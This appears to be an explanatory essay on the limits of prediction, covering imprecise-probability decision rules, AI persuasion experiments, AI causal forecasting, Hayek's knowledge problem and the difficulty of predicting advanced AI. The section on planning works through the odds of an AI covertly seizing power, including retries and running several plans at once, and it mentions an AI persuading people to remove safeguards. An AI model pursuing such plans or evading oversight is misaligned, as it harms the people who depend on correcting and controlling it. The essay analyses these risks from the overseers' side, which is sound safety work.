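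*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem can fail for agents who use ranges of probabilities, under the plausible existing rules for making decisions with them. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, picks a card marked "heads" or "tails" by a method nobody else knows. An agent can pay 40 for a bet that returns 100 if the coin landed heads. The chance of heads is 50%, so the bet is worth 10 on average. Someone then offers to tell the agent whether the coin matches the card. If it matches, the chance of heads equals the chance that the card says "heads", which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If it doesn't match, the chance of heads could also be anything from 0 to 100%. An agent that judges bets by the least favourable probability would refuse the bet after either answer, so it would pay up to 10 not to be told.

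Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that agents that represent uncertainty with a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. The agent in this example can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to take the bet whatever it hears. Blackwell's 1951 paper makes the more general point that if an agent chooses a complete plan before observing anything, a more informative source never raises the smallest worst-case loss the agent can guarantee, because the agent can always plan to ignore what the source adds.

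## What follows for planning by and around advanced AI

A plan with many steps can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If an AI's plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, all twenty succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now suppose the AI can retry each failed step once, and the first failure does no harm and doesn't affect the second attempt. Both attempts at a step fail only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95%.

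The AI gains all of this without better foresight. It only has to notice a failure and try again, which is a simple kind of feedback control. Often, though, retrying doesn't help, because the first failure alerts someone, uses up something irreplaceable, or has a cause that would defeat the second attempt too.

| Share of failures that rule out a second attempt | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
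|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One in five | 79% |
| Half | 59% |
| All | 36% |

Limits on prediction therefore matter most for plans whose steps cannot be repeated. The only way to improve such a plan is to make each step more reliable. If each step were 99% reliable, a 20-step plan would succeed 82% of the time without retries.

Whether an AI could reach 99% depends on why the steps fail. Better reasoning helps if the AI has misread evidence it already has. It helps much less if a step depends on the weather three weeks from now, on breaking a strong cipher, or on avoiding a guard who times each patrol by rolling dice. One step that nobody can predict better than a coin toss limits the whole plan to a 50% chance of success, however reliable the other nineteen are. A capable planner would look for a plan without such a step, or wait until its outcome is known before committing to the rest.

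An AI that secretly tries to seize power must take many steps that it cannot repeat. It has never done anything like this before, and people may shut it down after the first failure they see. People can hinder such plans by making failures easier to notice, which moves the AI to a lower row of the table.

An AI's inability to foresee everything is weak reassurance, because people achieve difficult goals without foreseeing everything. Nobody in 1961 could have predicted the course of the Apollo programme, and a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but Americans landed on the moon in 1969. Engineers tested the parts separately, fixed what failed and carried on. An AI competing with people only needs to do this better than they do. If people have a 90% chance of success at each of twenty steps, with no second tries, they complete all twenty 12% of the time. An AI with a 95% chance at each step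 completes them 36% of the time, about three times as often. The AI may also be able to try several plans. If five independent plans each have a 36% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, provided the early failures don't lead people to stop the later attempts.

The limits on prediction are most reassuring about the risk of a single elaborate plot that must go right the first time, but not very reassuring about an AI that works openly, gets better results than its rivals and slowly accumulates money and influence.

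### Influence over people

Many plans need people to cooperate, and people are hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable for any agent. They suggest that this could make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" over someone. Critics answer that people already manipulate one another without predicting anyone's brain. Advertisers and swindlers, for example, rely on average tendencies.

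Both sides could be right, because manipulators may have different goals. Suppose an AI talks to a million voters, and each conversation has an independent 2% chance of changing a vote. The AI cannot predict which votes will change, but it can be almost certain that the total will be between 19,500 and 20,500. If its plan instead depends on changing one particular official's mind, the same skill gives it a 2% chance of success.

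Recent experiments support the critics about averages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point, which suggests that persuasion did not depend much on predicting the individual. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

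A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed. This cut the checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it said. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

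AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. Compared with a control group, people gave 21p more of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a fundraiser.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation thus gave AI a modest influence over a group's average response, far short of lasting control over any individual. But if an AI can talk to someone every week, the effect of each conversation doesn't have to last, because the AI can check whether the person has drifted back and try again. Access to people may be a tighter limit than fading effects,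 since the participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation, and few people would do that unprompted.

None of this tests the claim about chaos directly, since opinions also drift back when people forget an argument or hear the other side. A better test would be to give an AI years of records about one person and ask it to predict that person's responses. If more detailed records stopped increasing its advantage over a forecast for the average person, that would be some evidence of a limit on how well the AI can predict that person.

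### Forecasts that could guide policy

Governments choosing a policy need to know what would happen if they adopted it. That takes a causal forecast, which gives the probability of one event if somebody makes another happen. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the first event if the second happens for any reason. Alexander uses the example of an election to show that the two forecasts can differ widely.

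Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. When it is weak, the opposition wins 80% of the time, and a recession follows 60% of the time whoever wins. When it is strong, the opposition wins 40% of the time, and a recession follows 10% of the time whoever wins. Overall, a recession follows 43% of opposition wins and about 23% of government wins. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the election result has no effect on the chance of a recession, which would be 35% whoever won if a coin toss picked the winner. A voter who mistook the conditional forecasts for causal ones would think that electing the opposition nearly doubles the risk.

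Forecasters can remove the error here by treating weak and strong economies separately. Alexander reports that AI could extend this to many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but an AI could handle them all at a higher cost. The method works only if the list includes everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

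About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In the institute's later tests on the strategy game Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked models for a probability, revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

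Lee and colleagues also used the simulated epidemic to test causal forecasts. They told the models that a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population would receive a vaccine, then ran the simulation with the vaccine to get the true range of outcomes. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. The models' errors were largest at the lowest coverage, probably because a vaccine that reaches nearly everyone stops the outbreak and leaves little to predict.

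Randomised trials allow a similar test in the real world, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the public plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how widely an outcome varies between people) on 862 effects from papers released after its training data ended. That is 0.8 points on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15. A simple baseline, which predicted the average effect from the other papers, had a median error of 0.082. Part of the error came from chance variation in the studies. Where Vivalt could subtract it, the model's squared error was less than half the baseline's.

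The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can make useful causal forecasts, but the questions were favourable to forecasting. Vivalt could match and check only 1,459 of 14,103 possible questions, and these came from well-documented studies whose results may be unusually easy to forecast. Most of the studies tested a limited change on people whose circumstances otherwise stayed the same, whereas an untried national policy may change prices, habits and officials' behaviour all at once.

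Some important conditional forecasts can never be fully scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chance of various catastrophes, including how it would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Only one of those conditions will come true, so forecasts for the others can't be checked. Even a perfect forecast might not show the causal effect of faster AI progress, because whatever speeds up AI, such as a lax law, could also affect the risk in other ways.

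Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, raises two further worries. The first is that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and some of the world's most powerful companies control the AI systems that would make them. The second is that a government buying its forecasts may lose the benefit of making them, since a good planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what could happen. Corporate control is more worrying when a forecast can fulfil itself, because an accurate forecast would not then show that the company had made it in good faith.

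### Running an economy from the centre

If AI can forecast the effects of policies, it might be able to plan a whole economy. The classic argument against central planning is economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, and that much of what they know is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A haulier, for example, knows which lorry will come back half empty. Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why.

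*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that, on Hayek's account, a planner has to collect the facts and also react in time when circumstances change.

Hayek's argument is about information, so making a planner more intelligent does not by itself answer it. The AI company Thinking Machines made the same point in a July 2026 statement, which DBx (2026) quotes on an economics blog. DBx concludes that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

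That goes too far, because AI also changes which information a planner can have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI turns local know-how into data that a head office can store and copy, and lets the head office process far more of it. A shopkeeper once knew best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but analysts hundreds of miles away may now be able to tell from a large retailer's sales records.

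Their model compares two ways of running a chain of cafés. If only the local manager can hold what she learns about the neighbourhood, she should own the café, because ownership gives her more reason to learn. If the head office can hold that knowledge too, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when the head office directs all the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value she could realise without the head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It can also be better below this threshold, for example when the head office's own effort matters a lot.

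Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will grow larger and local managers will have less independence. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but they do not show that one planner could run everything. In Project Syndicate in 2023, Daron Acemoglu also suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some forms of planning but holds that Hayek's argument survives.

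*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) proves that in some economies, back-and-forth communication needs exponentially less information than sending everything to a planner. Suppose a warehouse has a list of a million items, each in or out of stock, and a shop needs one of them. If the warehouse must report before it knows which item the shop needs, it has to send a million bits, one for each item. If the shop asks first, it can name the item in 20 bits and get its answer in one.

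The result counts more heavily against a planner that collects a single comprehensive report than against an AI that keeps asking questions, though that AI would be copying one of the market's main advantages. The AI would also need honest answers. A factory manager whose targets depend on what the factory can produce has a reason to understate it, and making the planner more intelligent does not remove that reason. The planner also cannot collect knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how a baker would cope without flour, which the baker may find out only when the flour runs out. AI will probably let some organisations plan on a larger scale, but the case for planning a whole economy remains weak.

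### Foreseeing what a more capable system will do

Developers of advanced AI have to plan around a system that may reason better than they do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting such a system is a more basic problem than alignment, the task of giving AI goals that match people's own. To know that a system is safe, developers must know what kinds of outcomes it will bring about.

A spectator who knows that a chess champion is trying to win can foresee the victory without foreseeing the moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people can't predict an advanced AI this way, because nobody knows the goals of a trained system well enough. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. Its makers think its goal is to solve mazes, but its goal may be to stand on red floors. Both goals produce the same behaviour in the maze, but a robot with the second goal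 would start painting the ground once it had access to red paint.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss a proof that no program can decide, for every possible AI, whether it is safe. Someone could build an AI that runs an arbitrary program and starts harming people if that program ever stops, so a universal safety checker would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The proof does little to show that a particular system can't be checked. As they point out, the same reasoning shows that no program can recognise every working calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators.

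Their own argument is more ambitious. They assume that no intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation without going through it. They argue that a method for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself. It would then know in advance what it was going to decide, which contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such method exists.

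The argument's weak point is its reliance on certainty. A host can be very confident of not poisoning the guests while still deciding what to cook. A safety method might likewise establish that some outcomes are very improbable while leaving most decisions open. It might also use far more computing power than the system has for thinking about itself, or records that the system cannot see. The argument still makes it doubtful that a quick and simple test could guarantee the conduct of a very capable system.

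Safety arguments can rest partly on what a system is able to do, whatever it decides. A program with no connection to a network cannot send an email. An AI would need energy, materials and machines to build factories, and people can see who is buying them. Such arguments do not require anyone to foresee a particular act, but they fail if a safeguard has a flaw or if the AI persuades somebody to remove it.

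A record of past conduct gives a different kind of support. If a system has completed 3,000 tasks without a harmful act, its makers can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about one in a thousand, because at a higher rate they would probably have seen at least one case. This holds only if future tasks resemble past ones. The red-loving robot, for example, had a perfect record until it found the paint. Even a rate of one in a thousand can be too high, because a system that does a million tasks a day would commit a thousand harmful acts daily.

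Overseers can also watch a system and correct it, as long as they can recover from its first mistake. Their interests are therefore the opposite of a hostile AI's. They want every failure of a dangerous plan to be visible and to end the plan, and they want to be able to survive and repair any failure of their own precautions.

### Technical progress and politics

AI's future also depends on how people respond to it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this response is much harder to foresee than technical progress. Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. AI propaganda was less widespread than he feared, and the internet did not split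 into separate ideological networks. The same pattern appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. Nardo judges its technical forecasts roughly on track, but the scenario had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

There are good reasons to expect AI's technical progress to be easier to forecast than its political and social effects. Forecasters could extend steady trends in computing, but no such trend shows whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, which may depend on a few leaders trying to anticipate one another. Knowing what AI can do also isn't enough to predict its social effects. Kokotajlo now says he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views, even though experiments have found that AI is very good at shifting them when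 people are paid to talk with it.

The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from only two scenarios, which share an author, and most forecasters did badly on technical progress too. Nardo also argues that forecasts are becoming less precise. *What 2026 Looks Like* described a single future, while *AI 2027* gave broad ranges of dates and two endings, despite a larger team and a shorter horizon. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics, but the later forecasters may have been more candid about their uncertainty.

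If Nardo is right, a plan that depends on one expected political response to AI is fragile, even if its technical assumptions are sound. Planners can prefer measures that would help under several responses and keep options open. They can also try to influence the response. A government can't easily forecast whether the public will react strongly to a serious AI accident, but it can decide beforehand who would investigate and who would have the power to switch the system off.
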